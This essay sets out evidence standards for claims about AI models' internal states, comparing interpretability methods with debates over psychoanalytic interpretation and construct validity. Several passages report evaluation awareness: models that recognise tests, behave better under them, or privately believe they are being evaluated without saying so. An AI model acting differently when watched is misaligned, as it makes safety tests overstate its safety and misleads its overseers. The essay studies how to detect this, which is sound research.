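# Evidence standards for claims about the internal states of AI systems

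## What a claim about an AI system's internal state asserts

A claim about the internal state of an AI system concerns what a neural network represents, believes or tracks at a given moment, as opposed to the text or action it produces. Examples are "the model represents this sentence as false" and "the model suspects a test". Researchers can record every number inside a network while it runs, but they have to infer what the numbers stand for. Their evidence comes from small classifiers applied to the numbers, experiments that change them, translations of them into prose, and the system's own answers to questions about itself.

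Developers now base safety judgements on these inferences. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why the AI company Anthropic has moved its interpretability team towards work with a near-term use in safety. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic makes a typical claim in its safety report on another model, Claude Sonnet 5, writing that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". It adds that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results overstate how safe it is in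 ordinary use, so it matters what the claim about internal representations asserts.

### From text to activations

A large language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) illustrate this with the prompt "New Orleans is in". Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers, usually thousands of entries long. The lists then pass through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "in" also reflects "New" and "Orleans". A small neural network then transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the final token's list alone, and a good model gives "Louisiana"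 a high probability and "banana" a low one. To produce longer text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one piece of input. The weights, the fixed numbers that govern each step, are set by training. The training program has the model predict the next token of a passage, compares the prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. No engineer decides that a certain entry at a certain layer will stand for falsehood. If something in the activations does stand for falsehood, it arose because it helped with prediction or with later training, and somebody has to find it.

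Herrmann and Levinstein describe researchers as having perfect access to a model at the low level, while the procedures it follows at a higher level remain opaque. Researchers can read the whole activation for "Penguins can fly", change one entry, and rerun the model from exactly the same starting point, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But a printout of that activation would show several thousand decimals, with no label marking the sentence as false.

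### Neurons, features, circuits and the word "mechanistic"

Researchers describe networks at different scales. A neuron is a single unit of a layer, and it outputs one number. Early work on image classifiers suggested that individual neurons encode attributes such as redness or a vertical edge, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

A feature is a neuron or, more often, a direction in activation space (a fixed pattern of proportions across many neurons) that someone claims represents one concept. Many researchers suspect that networks store concepts "in superposition", as nearly perpendicular directions, which would let a layer hold more concepts than it has neurons.

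A claim that a network contains a circuit asserts that a subset of its components and connections carries out one task. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of induction heads, a mechanism made of attention components. When the input is "ABABA", some of these components search for an earlier "A" and others attend to the token that followed it, which explains how the model can predict "B".

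Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the inner item the vehicle and what it stands for the content. An experimenter can measure, delete or strengthen a vehicle, but can't measure its content directly and has to argue for a claim about what the vehicle stands for.

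Mechanistic interpretability is the usual name for research of this kind, but its meaning has drifted. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term in 2020 to distinguish the analysis of circuits from methods that highlight the pixels an image classifier depends on. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish two technical senses. The narrow sense covers only work that discovers causal mechanisms inside the network that explain all or part of the path from input to output. The broad sense covers any description of a model's internals, causal or not. People also use the term for a research community or the entire field. Researchers can therefore call a paper mechanistic even if it hasn't shown that anything it describes affects what the model does.

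### What a decoder finds and what it brings

The claim that a model represents "Penguins can fly" as false could mean different things. The weakest reading is that an observer can tell from the activation that the sentence is false. A stronger reading is that the model itself uses this information when it produces its output. A still stronger one is that the state is about falsehood, so it would be mistaken if it occurred in response to a true sentence. The claim may also mean that the model believes the sentence is false.

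*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) introduces notation that distinguishes these readings. Let s be the sentence and h(s) its activation, a list of d real numbers. The model S splits into a lower part that turns s into h(s) and an upper part that turns h(s) into the output. Let Z be the property of interest, here whether the sentence is true or false. The decoding claim is that h(s) carries information about Z, meaning that the two are statistically dependent across many sentences (I(h; Z) > 0). Researchers usually support this claim with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict Z from activations and tested on sentences not used in training.

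Decoding a concept from a system's internal state does not by itself show that the system knows the concept. Goedecke points out in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind* that a string of zeros could be said to encode all the prime numbers, provided the reader brings a rule for which positions to pick. The rule selects the second, third, fifth and seventh zeros and so on, so it supplies all the information about primes. A string that never varies carries no information, and a test on fresh cases would expose the trick. Goedecke's other example is harder to dismiss. He cannot read German well enough to recognise verbs, but a mind-reader fluent in German could watch how his brain responds to various combinations of letters and assemble from those responses a pattern that appears whenever he looks at a German verb. That pattern would hold up on new sentences, but it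 still would not show that he knows what a German verb looks like.

The same objection applies to language models. The lists that enter the first layer record which words the sentence contains, and a decoder with facts about penguins built in could compute from them that the sentence is false. The later layers can only rearrange the information about Z that was in the input. They can't add to it, because the model computes h(s) from s, so I(h; Z) can never exceed I(s; Z). Successful decoding is therefore evidence about the model only to the extent that the decoder did little of the computation itself.

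For this reason researchers keep probes simple and usually linear, meaning that the probe only takes a weighted sum of the entries. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning with an example from vision. Signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify the object in view, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. Later, in a region of the visual cortex, a linear decoder can read off certain properties of the object, so the information has become usable. Information is always usable by some particular reader, though, just as an encrypted file is readable only by someone with the key. A linear probe is a guess about what the network's own later layers can read. Baker and colleagues note that for brains this guess may be too strict, since single neurons can perform nonlinear operations, or too lax, since real connections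 are sparse.

### Whether the model uses it

Even information in a convenient format may have no effect on what the system does. To show that the model uses the difference between true and false, a researcher has to change the activation and observe the output. Harding proposes an intervention that removes what h(s) carries about Z and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model's answers to questions about birds get worse after the removal, that is evidence that it was using the difference, and if they stay the same, that is evidence against the claim, however well the probe scored.

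Anthropic's sentence about Sonnet 5 is, on its face, a claim about decoding, namely that something in the activations distinguishes tests from real conversations. The company's remark that the behavioural effects are modest is about use, and suggests that the model's behaviour depends only a little on this difference so far. Calling this "awareness" goes further than either statement.

Harding defines use relative to a particular task, so an activation might represent truth relative to answering questions but not relative to translating. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that building the task into the definition makes statements about what a model represents much less general, and so less useful in explanations. For safety purposes, the narrower statement may fit the evidence better, because an experiment on one task shows use only on that task.

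### When a physical state can be wrong

One physical thing can carry information about another without representing it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes, and this requires no mind or purpose. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a rock with a thermometer. Both convey information, but only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature. A representation, unlike information in this sense, can be false.

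Baker and colleagues show why it is so hard to explain error in terms of information alone. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain area responds to faces and to such outlets in exactly the same way. If we consider only the information it carries, it signals "face or outlet" and is always right. We can call its response to an outlet a mistake only if we have some reason to say that its function is to detect faces.

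Suppose a direction in activation space is active for false sentences and also for true but surprising ones, such as "Bananas are berries". The model could be misrepresenting the sentence about bananas as false or correctly representing it as false-or-surprising, and further decoding will not settle which. The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers a way to settle it by looking at function. On his account, internal states represent when they stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and interact in internal processes, both in the service of some task. He looks to natural selection and learning to explain why such systems arise. For language models, training is an obvious candidate for what fixes the function. But Harding points out that these models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and it is not clear which of them does so. A state that formed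 because it helped predict what people write next may have the function of tracking what writers would assert, which often differs from what is true.

This step requires evidence from cases where one of the rival contents applies and the others do not. Such cases are scarce. Herrmann and Levinstein note that researchers can test only on settled, unambiguous facts, and on such facts "true" coincides with "true and easily verifiable online" and with "true and believed by most Westerners".

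A second kind of evidence comes from the model's errors. In Harding's example, a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation so that it represents a noun should correct the classification. *Representation in large language models* argues that the criteria should omit misrepresentation because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. That may be right as a matter of definition, but anyone who says that a model gave a wrong answer because it represented a false sentence as true is assuming that models can misrepresent, and needs to explain what that means.

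### Belief, intention and feeling

Williams and colleagues point out that believing the house is on fire is very different from intending to make it true. Both states have the same content, so evidence about content does not show which one a system has. This matters for claims about dishonesty because, on the standard definitions they cite, a liar asserts something he does not believe, and a deceiver intends to cause a false belief. Finding a direction in a system's activations that separates true sentences from false ones does not establish that the system has the relevant belief or intention.

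Some critics hold that a language model cannot have beliefs at all, since all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of a system with its means. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, and they track the truth anyway, in some domains some of the time, because it helps. Whether a given model does so is then an empirical matter, and they set four requirements, each of which a state can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

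- Accuracy: the state matches the facts on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it survives rephrasing and logical combination, so that a model that rejects "Penguins can fly" accepts "Penguins cannot fly".
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works for birds, cities and numbers.
- Use: the state guides what the model outputs.

This is a demanding list, and people describe models in everyday terms without testing every item on it. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was under evaluation, based on activations translated into text and on independent checks. Such checks can make it likely that the information is present and has effects, but "believed" also implies coherence and uniformity, which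 need separate tests.

Claims that a system feels something assert the most. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and averaged the activations to obtain one direction per emotion. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions when it chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues call this "functional emotions" and state that it does not imply any subjective experience.

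The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think that even calling a model's emotions "functional" claims too much. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and persists for a while. They find no such changes in the model, only a learned concept of fear that shifts the output as any other piece of context would. Sofroniew and colleagues partly agree. They found no emotional state that persists in the activations, but they add that the model could keep track of one by attending back to earlier tokens. Goldenberg and Gross would accept the claim given evidence of sustained changes in attention, processing speed and response. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) instead requires that the states track the system's own operating history and are not fully explained by the emotion concepts in human writing. Meeting both conditions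 would not settle whether the model feels anything, because Goldenberg and Gross do not require conscious feeling for emotion, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* warns that an internal feature can influence behaviour without producing any experience.

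## Interpretations in psychoanalysis and how they were tested

Psychoanalysis, the theory and treatment that Sigmund Freud began to develop in the 1890s, also makes claims about inner states that nobody can observe. Even the patient can't, since the theory holds that they are unconscious. An analyst infers a wish or a memory that would explain what the patient says and does. Philosophers, psychologists and analysts argued for much of the twentieth century about when to believe such an inference, and many of their arguments apply to anyone who interprets hidden contents.

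### From free association to a hidden cause

Freud's central idea was that people repress distressing wishes and memories, pushing them out of consciousness, and that the repressed material returns in disguised form. Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science and a leading critic of Freud's reasoning, sets out the theory in *A century of psychoanalysis* (2012). According to Freud, a neurotic symptom, the story of a dream and a slip of the tongue are all compromises between a repressed impulse and a force in the mind that censors it. This causal claim implies that the symptom, dream or slip would not have occurred without the repressed impulse.

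Freud looked for the impulse by asking patients to associate freely, reporting whatever came to mind without selecting. With a dream, he noted the thoughts each part brought up, then chose one wishful thought among them as the dream's cause. He had devised the method for symptoms. Because patients told him their dreams while associating to their symptoms, he extended both the method and the idea of a compromise to dreams, and a year later to slips. Grünbaum calls the extension to dreams bold, if not rash, because even if free association had found the causes of symptoms, that would not show that it can find the causes of dreams.

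In *Constructions in Analysis*, Freud (1937) uses "interpretation" for the reading of a single item, such as one slip, and "construction" for an account of a whole piece of the patient's forgotten early life. In his example, the analyst tells a patient that he once believed he was his mother's sole owner, that a baby then arrived, that his mother went away for a time and never again devoted herself to him alone, and that his feelings towards her became mixed. The analyst builds this story from dreams, associations and the feelings that the patient repeats towards the analyst, which Freud called transference.

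Freud compares the analyst's work to archaeology. The analyst did not live through the patient's past and so cannot remember it, but he can infer it, as an excavator infers where columns stood from depressions in the floor. Freud thinks the analyst has the easier task because everything essential in the mind is preserved, as at Pompeii, and has only become inaccessible. Without this assumption, there might be no definite buried fact for each construction to match. Freud supports it only by remarking that one may doubt whether any psychical structure is ever completely destroyed.

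### The patient's yes and no

Freud wrote the 1937 paper to answer a well-known scientist's complaint that analysts play "Heads I win, tails you lose" with their patients. He said that analysts take a patient's agreement as showing that an interpretation is right, and treat disagreement as resistance, which they also take as showing that it is right.

Freud replies that analysts take neither a patient's yes nor his no at face value. A patient may say yes because he sees that the construction is correct, or because agreeing is a convenient way to stop the analyst from investigating further. The yes has value only if the patient goes on to produce new memories that complete or extend the construction. A no has even less value. It occasionally expresses legitimate dissent, but far more often, Freud says, it comes from resistance or from a construction that covers only part of the truth, so the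 only safe conclusion is that the construction is incomplete.

Freud puts more trust in indirect confirmation. When a patient says "I've never thought of that", he takes it without hesitation as an admission that the analyst is right about the unconscious. He also counts an association whose content resembles the construction. He illustrates this with a story from outside analysis. A colleague brought his wife to him because she refused to have sex, and Freud warned her about the consequences for her husband's health and their marriage. The husband interrupted to say that an Englishman in whom Freud had diagnosed a brain tumour "has died too". Freud took the puzzling "too" to mean that his warning was right, as his diagnosis of the Englishman had been.

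Freud's third example is a slip. A patient kept dreaming of the name "Jauner", and Freud suggested that he meant "Gauner", German for swindler. The patient answered that this seemed too far-fetched, but he pronounced "gewagt" (far-fetched) as "jewagt". Freud treats the slip as confirming the interpretation that the patient was rejecting. But Freud had just brought up the swap of J for G, and the patient might have repeated it simply because it was on his mind.

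Freud does say what would count against a construction. If it is wrong, the patient is unaffected and answers neither yes nor no, and if nothing further develops, the analyst should conclude that he made a mistake. The scientist's complaint is therefore unfair as it stands. But Freud weakens this test by adding that silence may only mean a delayed reaction, and he sets no time limit. When guilt or a need to suffer keeps a patient from improving, Freud counts a clear worsening of symptoms as a sign that the construction is at least nearly right. In every example, the analyst decides whether a remark echoes the construction. For a final verdict, Freud points to the further course of the analysis, and he quotes a servant in a farce who answers every question by saying that all will become clear in time.

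A deeper worry is suggestion, in which an interpreter's influence produces the evidence that seems to confirm his interpretation. Freud says that critics have enormously exaggerated this danger and that it never occurred in his own practice, but an analyst who had influenced his patients without noticing would say the same. He also reports that some patients, after hearing a construction, had recollections that they called "unnaturally distinct". They saw the faces of the people involved, the rooms where the event might have happened, or the furniture, but did not recall the event itself. Freud supposed that the repressed memory was pushing towards consciousness and that resistance had diverted it onto neighbouring objects. But people who have just heard a story about their own childhood may simply picture the scene, and nothing he reports shows which explanation is correct.

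### Popper's charge and what it misses

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought the problem went beyond the handling of individual patients. In a lecture on how to tell science from pseudo-science, Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls a conversation with Alfred Adler, a rival of Freud's who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper told him about a child's case that did not seem to fit his theory. Adler easily analysed it, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that with this new case, Adler's experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that the earlier cases were no better than this one, and that each had shown only that Adler could describe a case in the terms of his theory.

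In Popper's best-known illustration, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation, which means turning an impulse to a higher purpose. Adler's theory can explain both men just as easily. By contrast, Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced during an eclipse. It would have been refuted if astronomers had found no displacement in 1919. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would contradict it, and that psychoanalysis failed this test. He still thought that much of what Freud and Adler said was important and might one day become part of a testable psychology.

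In her survey of the debate in *Adolf Grünbaum*, Von Eckardt (1983) shows that the charge conflates two complaints. One is about the theory's logic. The philosopher Ernest Nagel argued that Freud's formulations are so loose that nobody can tell whether they imply a given consequence or merely bring it to mind. The other is about how Freudians behave when evidence goes against them. Frank Cioffi accused Freud of stating hypotheses narrowly before the evidence came in and reading them more broadly afterwards. He added that Freud first accepted evidence from children's behaviour and patients' actual histories, and when that evidence went against him, fell back on what trained analysts found in their sessions.

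A hypothesis can still be testable when it is vague about single acts. Wesley Salmon pointed out that unconscious hostility towards a father may show itself in so many ways that almost any single action is compatible with it, but not every overall pattern of behaviour is. John Hospers similarly argued that if the theory of the Oedipus complex says one of a finite list of signs must appear, a person who shows none of them does not have the complex.

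Grünbaum rejects Popper's conclusion. Murderers and rescuers both exist, he says, so a good psychology should be able to explain both. The explanations in Popper's example are easy to produce only because the imagined analyst may assume repression in one man and sublimation in the other without independent evidence, and Popper never shows that psychoanalysis permits this more freely than physics does. Freud also sometimes conceded that evidence counted against his views. In 1897 he gave up the hypothesis that sexual abuse in childhood causes hysteria in adults, partly because it implied an implausibly high rate of abuse. In 1909 he recognised that the life history of the patient known as the Rat Man contradicted his earlier account of obsessional neurosis. Later he acknowledged that the recurrent dreams of men traumatised in war conflicted with his theory of dreams.

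These cases show that parts of the theory can fail a test, but they don't make interpretations of an individual slip or dream testable, the kind Adler supplied so readily. A theory may rule out certain statistics about hysteria and still put almost no limit on what an analyst can find in one patient's associations.

### Why a fitting case may give no support

Grünbaum thinks the real weakness of psychoanalysis is that the evidence does not support it, rather than that it is irrefutable. His reasoning depends on a distinction between positive and supportive instances. A positive instance follows from the theory together with the circumstances of the case, and a supportive instance also makes the theory more credible.

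Grünbaum's example is the hypothesis that drinking a lot of coffee for two weeks cures a cold. Someone with a cold who drinks the coffee and recovers is a positive instance, but most colds clear up within two weeks anyway. The support that an observation E gives to a hypothesis H depends on the ratio P(E | H) / P(E | not H), which is how much more likely the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For the coffee drinker the ratio is close to 1, so even a thousand such cases would hardly support the hypothesis. Only a comparison with people who had colds and drank no coffee could show whether the coffee made a difference.

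He adds the rule that a researcher has to settle whether an outcome follows from the theory without relying on knowledge of whether it occurred. Otherwise the researcher can decide after the fact that the theory implied it. Freud's indirect confirmations break this rule, because nobody had said before the husband spoke that a remark about a dead Englishman would count in favour of Freud's advice.

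The evidence for repression itself also lacks the necessary comparisons. Freud claimed that people tend to forget what is disagreeable, but he also conceded that distressing memories can be especially hard to shake off. Something other than painfulness must therefore affect which experiences people forget. An analyst who finds a forgotten painful memory can't assume that the pain caused the forgetting, let alone that the forgetting caused a symptom, without knowing how often people forget painful experiences and how often they remember them. Grünbaum (1985) argues in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* that Freud's reasoning would fail even if the observations from treatment were sound, and that the observations are themselves suspect.

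### The Tally Argument

Freud did have a possible answer to the worry about suggestion, and Grünbaum gave it a name. The Tally Argument takes its name from the idea that an interpretation will cure a patient only if it tallies with something real in him. In Grünbaum's reconstruction, which draws on a lecture of 1917, it runs as follows:

1. Only psychoanalysis can give a patient correct insight into the unconscious causes of his neurosis.
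2. Only such correct insight can cure the neurosis.
3. So if a patient in analysis is cured, the insight he gained there was correct.

If the premises were true, this would be a strong reply. An analyst might talk a patient into accepting a false story, but the false story would not cure him, so cures would distinguish true interpretations from merely persuasive ones. Together, the premises also imply a risky prediction of the kind Popper wanted, namely that nobody recovers from a neurosis without psychoanalysis.

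People do recover without psychoanalysis. In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck argued that it did no better than letting people get on with their lives. By Von Eckardt's account, he held that firm evidence for the therapy would require an improvement rate above two thirds, or above that of a suitable untreated group, and that no adequate study showed either. Eysenck at first used one rate of spontaneous recovery for all neuroses. After critics objected, he accepted that the rate varies with the disorder and asked for untreated groups matched by diagnosis. Lasting recoveries among untreated people would show that at least one premise of the Tally Argument is false, even if psychoanalysis comfortably beat the untreated rate.

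A defender could give up the first premise and suppose that these people reached the right insight on their own. The success of rival therapies makes this harder to believe. Grünbaum read the outcome studies available by the late 1970s as showing that many kinds of psychotherapy are better than nothing, and that either they do about equally well or behavioural treatment does better. To keep the second premise, a defender would have to say that behavioural treatment succeeds because patients happen to discover their repressed wishes during it.

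Even if psychoanalysis did outperform its rivals, the insight might not be what helped. Grünbaum separates the ingredients of a treatment that are curative according to its theory from those that are incidental, such as regular attention from a sympathetic listener. He calls a treatment an inadvertent placebo if the supposedly curative ingredients do nothing for the disorder but doctor and patient both credit them with the improvement. Researchers can't detect this by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, because untreated patients receive neither kind of ingredient.

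Freud's 1937 paper says that often the patient never recovers the repressed memory but becomes firmly convinced that the construction is true, which has the same therapeutic effect. If conviction works as well as memory, a cure shows that the patient believed the construction. If patients can also come to believe false constructions, which is the question the critics raised, a cure doesn't show that the construction was true.

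Several philosophers reply that Freud never relied on the argument in this form. *The "Tally Argument" and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* (1990) holds that he was not committed to anything as extreme as the claim that only psychoanalysis cures, and that Grünbaum's account of him is historically inaccurate. Derksen (1992), in *Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?*, agrees that Grünbaum gave the argument too much importance. He also disputes Grünbaum's praise of Freud as a sophisticated methodologist for seeing that he needed the argument. Derksen answers that modern evangelists would count as sophisticated methodologists by the same reasoning, and that the argument was only one of many Freud used against his critics.

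In *Freud's 'Tally' Argument, Placebo Control Treatments, and the Evaluation of Psychotherapy*, John Greenwood tries to defend part of Freud's argument. He reads it as a claim about what follows from the psychoanalytic explanation of successful treatment, not as a claim that the treatment succeeds. He concedes that Freud never established those consequences empirically, but he thinks the argument highlights a difference that psychotherapy researchers often neglect, between testing whether a treatment works and testing an explanation of why it works.

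The historical replies may well be right about Freud, but they weaken his followers' case for psychoanalytic interpretations. If Freud never held that only true insight cures patients, then cures were never a reason to think the insights true, and his followers need other evidence for them.

### Can ordinary understanding do the job?

Some defenders of psychoanalysis, including Jürgen Habermas and Paul Ricoeur, held that critics had applied the wrong standard because psychoanalysis is a discipline of interpretation, not a natural science. According to Habermas, the general theory supplies outlines of life stories, and a particular story is confirmed when the patient recognises himself in it and is freed by doing so. Physicists can confirm a theory without any such response from the objects they study.

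Grünbaum objects that Habermas makes the patient a privileged judge, which Freud did not. Freud would accept a construction that the patient denied if the patient's words and behavior as a whole supported it. Habermas also thought psychoanalysis was unique in that a failed test could be blamed on either the theory or the patient's resistance. Physicists face a similar choice whenever a prediction fails, since either the theory or one of the assumptions used to derive the prediction may be wrong.

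The patient's verdict at the end of a successful treatment is also open to doubt. In letters to The New York Review of Books about an article of October 1980, Grünbaum and the critic Edward Rothstein dispute what follows from the work of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of the psychologists' experiments, people watched a filmed interview with a teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. Those who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent more attractive. Many insisted that these features had affected how much they liked him, but according to the experimenters, how much they liked him had affected their opinion of the features. Grünbaum infers that a patient who reports having found the cause of his neurosis may only be repeating a theory he has learned from his analyst. He also cites evidence collected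 by the analyst Judd Marmor that therapists influence even their patients' supposedly free associations.

Rothstein has a good reply to the experiment. A man can hardly act like a cold martinet without changing his expression and mannerisms, so the viewers may have been right about what influenced them. But Rothstein grants that an analysed patient's agreement proves little, because the point when a patient's reports become trustworthy is judged by the theory's own criteria, which include whether the reports agree with the theory.

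The philosopher Thomas Nagel, drawing on fellow philosopher Richard Wollheim, made the most appealing defence. In a 1994 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Nagel agrees with Grünbaum that psychoanalytic hypotheses are about causes and need empirical support, but he thinks everyday psychology can provide it. He argues that we constantly and very successfully explain one another's behaviour by motives, and that Freud extended this kind of explanation to motives people don't know they have. For example, when a young man forgot the word "aliquis" in a line of Virgil, Freud traced the lapse to the man's fear that his mistress was pregnant. Nagel says no statistics could confirm that explanation. We have to judge whether it credibly extends a way of explaining that works elsewhere, and whether it is better than the alternatives.

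Grünbaum answers that even common sense rests on comparisons. We are entitled to say that insults make people angry because anger is more common among people who have been insulted than among people who have not. Freud's general claim that unpleasant motives cause slips can be checked in the same way, whatever we think of the young man's case. Credibility also settles little in practice. Nagel found it obvious that an elderly man fell asleep whenever stock market reports came on the radio because his father had ordered him to listen to them more than fifty years earlier. Grünbaum suggests that the man was bored. He asks whether the man stopped falling asleep once he remembered the order, and notes that a psychiatrist had already told the man that the habit probably expressed difficult feelings about his father.

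Nagel and Wollheim also objected that Grünbaum should not blame suggestion without a theory of how it works. Grünbaum's position is stronger on this point. Pharmacologists knew that patients' expectations could make a drug look effective long before they knew the mechanism, and they were right to control for this effect.

Nagel is surely right that we often know why a friend did something without running a study. But we can usually check our explanation by asking him or seeing what he does next, and we drop it if it doesn't fit what we learn. An explanation by unconscious motives has the same familiar form but is much harder to correct in these ways.

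### Confirmation from outside the consulting room

If patients' agreement and recovery can't settle whether an interpretation is correct, another check is to have several analysts read the same material independently. The field's history gives little reason to expect them to agree, at least on causes. In the 1994 letters, Grünbaum points to schools that began with Freud's ideas and then denied most of them. Freud had attributed disorders to conflicts over sexual and aggressive wishes. Heinz Kohut attributed them to failures in a child's surroundings in the first two years, and credited cures to the analyst's empathy instead of insight. Object relations theorists, among them Melanie Klein, held that the quality of maternal care mattered most. Each school could find its own account credible, and agreement within one school would be weak evidence because its members learned to interpret from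 the same teachers.

Facts that don't depend on the interpreter are better evidence. A construction describes events, so a relative or a written record may confirm or contradict it, which is how the Rat Man's history came to count against Freud. Memories that patients recover in treatment also need independent confirmation, however vivid they are. Grünbaum cites research showing that suggestion can induce false memories.

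General psychoanalytic claims can be tested on people who have never been in analysis. Freud held that repressed homosexuality is a necessary cause of paranoia. Grünbaum inferred that, if so, paranoia among men should become rarer as the taboo on homosexuality weakens. He also cited contrary evidence that some openly homosexual people are paranoid and that some paranoid people feel persecuted only by members of the opposite sex. Nagel thought the hypothesis implausible anyway, but denied that Freud's contribution depended on it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik challenged Wollheim's claim that very young children conceive of thoughts as bodily things such as food or faeces. She wrote that developmental psychologists had studied children's ideas about the mind by experiment and observation and had found no trace of this.

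Some of the outside evidence favoured psychoanalysis. Howard Shevrin, a psychologist and analyst, described experiments on people with symptoms such as phobias. Analysts chose some of each patient's words and short phrases, which they believed came from the unconscious cause of the symptom. The experimenters then showed the patient these words, either too briefly to notice or long enough to read, and recorded the brain's responses. The responses could be used to group the words correctly when the patient was unaware of them, but not when he could read them. Shevrin suggests that some defence takes effect once the patient becomes aware of the words.

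This is better evidence than a patient's agreement, because the patient could not have produced the grouping to please his analyst. It supports the analysts' judgement that the words belong together in the patient's mind. It doesn't show that the conflict they inferred links the words, or that the conflict causes the phobia. To show causation, someone would have to change the conflict and see what happened to the phobia.

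### What carries over to neural networks

Researchers who interpret neural networks face a similar problem, though the comparison is only an analogy. Suppose a researcher names a direction in a model's activations "deception" after reading a few transcripts in which it is active. If he keeps reading transcripts with that name in mind, he will find passages that fit, as Adler would have, and the method may create its own confirmation. He can partly guard against this by following Grünbaum's rule about timing and writing down, before he looks, which new inputs should activate the direction and which should not. Asking the model whether it was being deceptive can also introduce suggestion, because the question supplies the idea.

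AI researchers can run a comparison that psychoanalysts can't. Once a patient has heard a construction, the analyst can't find out how the same patient would have responded to a false one instead. Researchers can copy, rerun and alter a network, so they can offer the true interpretation to one copy and a false one to another, keep everything else identical, and see whether the answers differ.

Copies also help with the question the Tally Argument failed to settle, whether an interpretation's usefulness shows that it is true. If a developer weakens the "deception" direction and the model becomes more honest, the name could still be wrong. The change may have made the model more cautious about everything and improved honesty as a side effect, which would be the counterpart of an inadvertent placebo. Psychotherapy researchers needed large groups of matched patients to separate such explanations,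 and even then the patients differed. With a network, the developer can make an equally large change in an unrelated direction in another copy and compare the results on the same inputs.

It is as uncertain whether independent interpreters will agree about a network as it was for Freud's cases. Two teams can study exactly the same network without seeing each other's labels, which two analysts could not do with a living patient. Agreement between the teams would mean little if both used the same software or the same list of expected concepts, and teams that use different methods sometimes reach different explanations.

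However, researchers interpreting a network are worse off than Freud in one respect. A construction about childhood claims that something happened, and a brother or an old letter might confirm or refute it. There is no comparable independent evidence of what a direction in activation space represents, unless researchers have built the model so that they already know the answer. Otherwise, they need some other reason to think that their measure tracks what they named it after, a problem that psychologists call construct validity.

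## Measuring what cannot be observed

Psychologists measure anxiety, hostility and intelligence, although nobody can observe any of them directly. In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what publishers should investigate before releasing a test, and its report introduced the term construct validity for this problem. Two of its members explained the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). A construct is an attribute that researchers suppose people have and expect test scores to reflect. An employer who wants a test to predict sales can compare the scores with sales figures. No such record exists for anxiety, so anyone who claims to measure it has to support the claim with indirect evidence.

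### What a good measure should do

Suppose that scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) If the only claim is that X predicts sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. The correlation could also suggest that X measures proneness to anxiety, but X might instead measure academic ambition.

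Cronbach and Meehl show how further results could help decide whether a test, X, measures anxiety or ambition. In their example, students' scores on X correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense they are, 0.55 with how badly painful shocks disrupt their thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Average scores are highest among patients with anxiety states and lowest among those with psychopathic personalities. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which should correlate with ambition, so ambition is a poor explanation of the scores.

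Comparing groups in this way is called a known-groups test. The psychologists Thurstone and Chave checked their scale of attitudes to the church by comparing church members with people who did not attend. If the groups had scored the same, that would have cast serious doubt on the scale. But Cronbach and Meehl add that too sharp a separation would also count against it, since some members dislike the church and some outsiders are fond of it. The same should hold for a probe meant to detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The probe should score higher on tests than on real conversations, but if it separated them perfectly, it would probably be detecting the format of the tests, since a model presumably fails to recognize some tests and mistakes some real conversations for tests.

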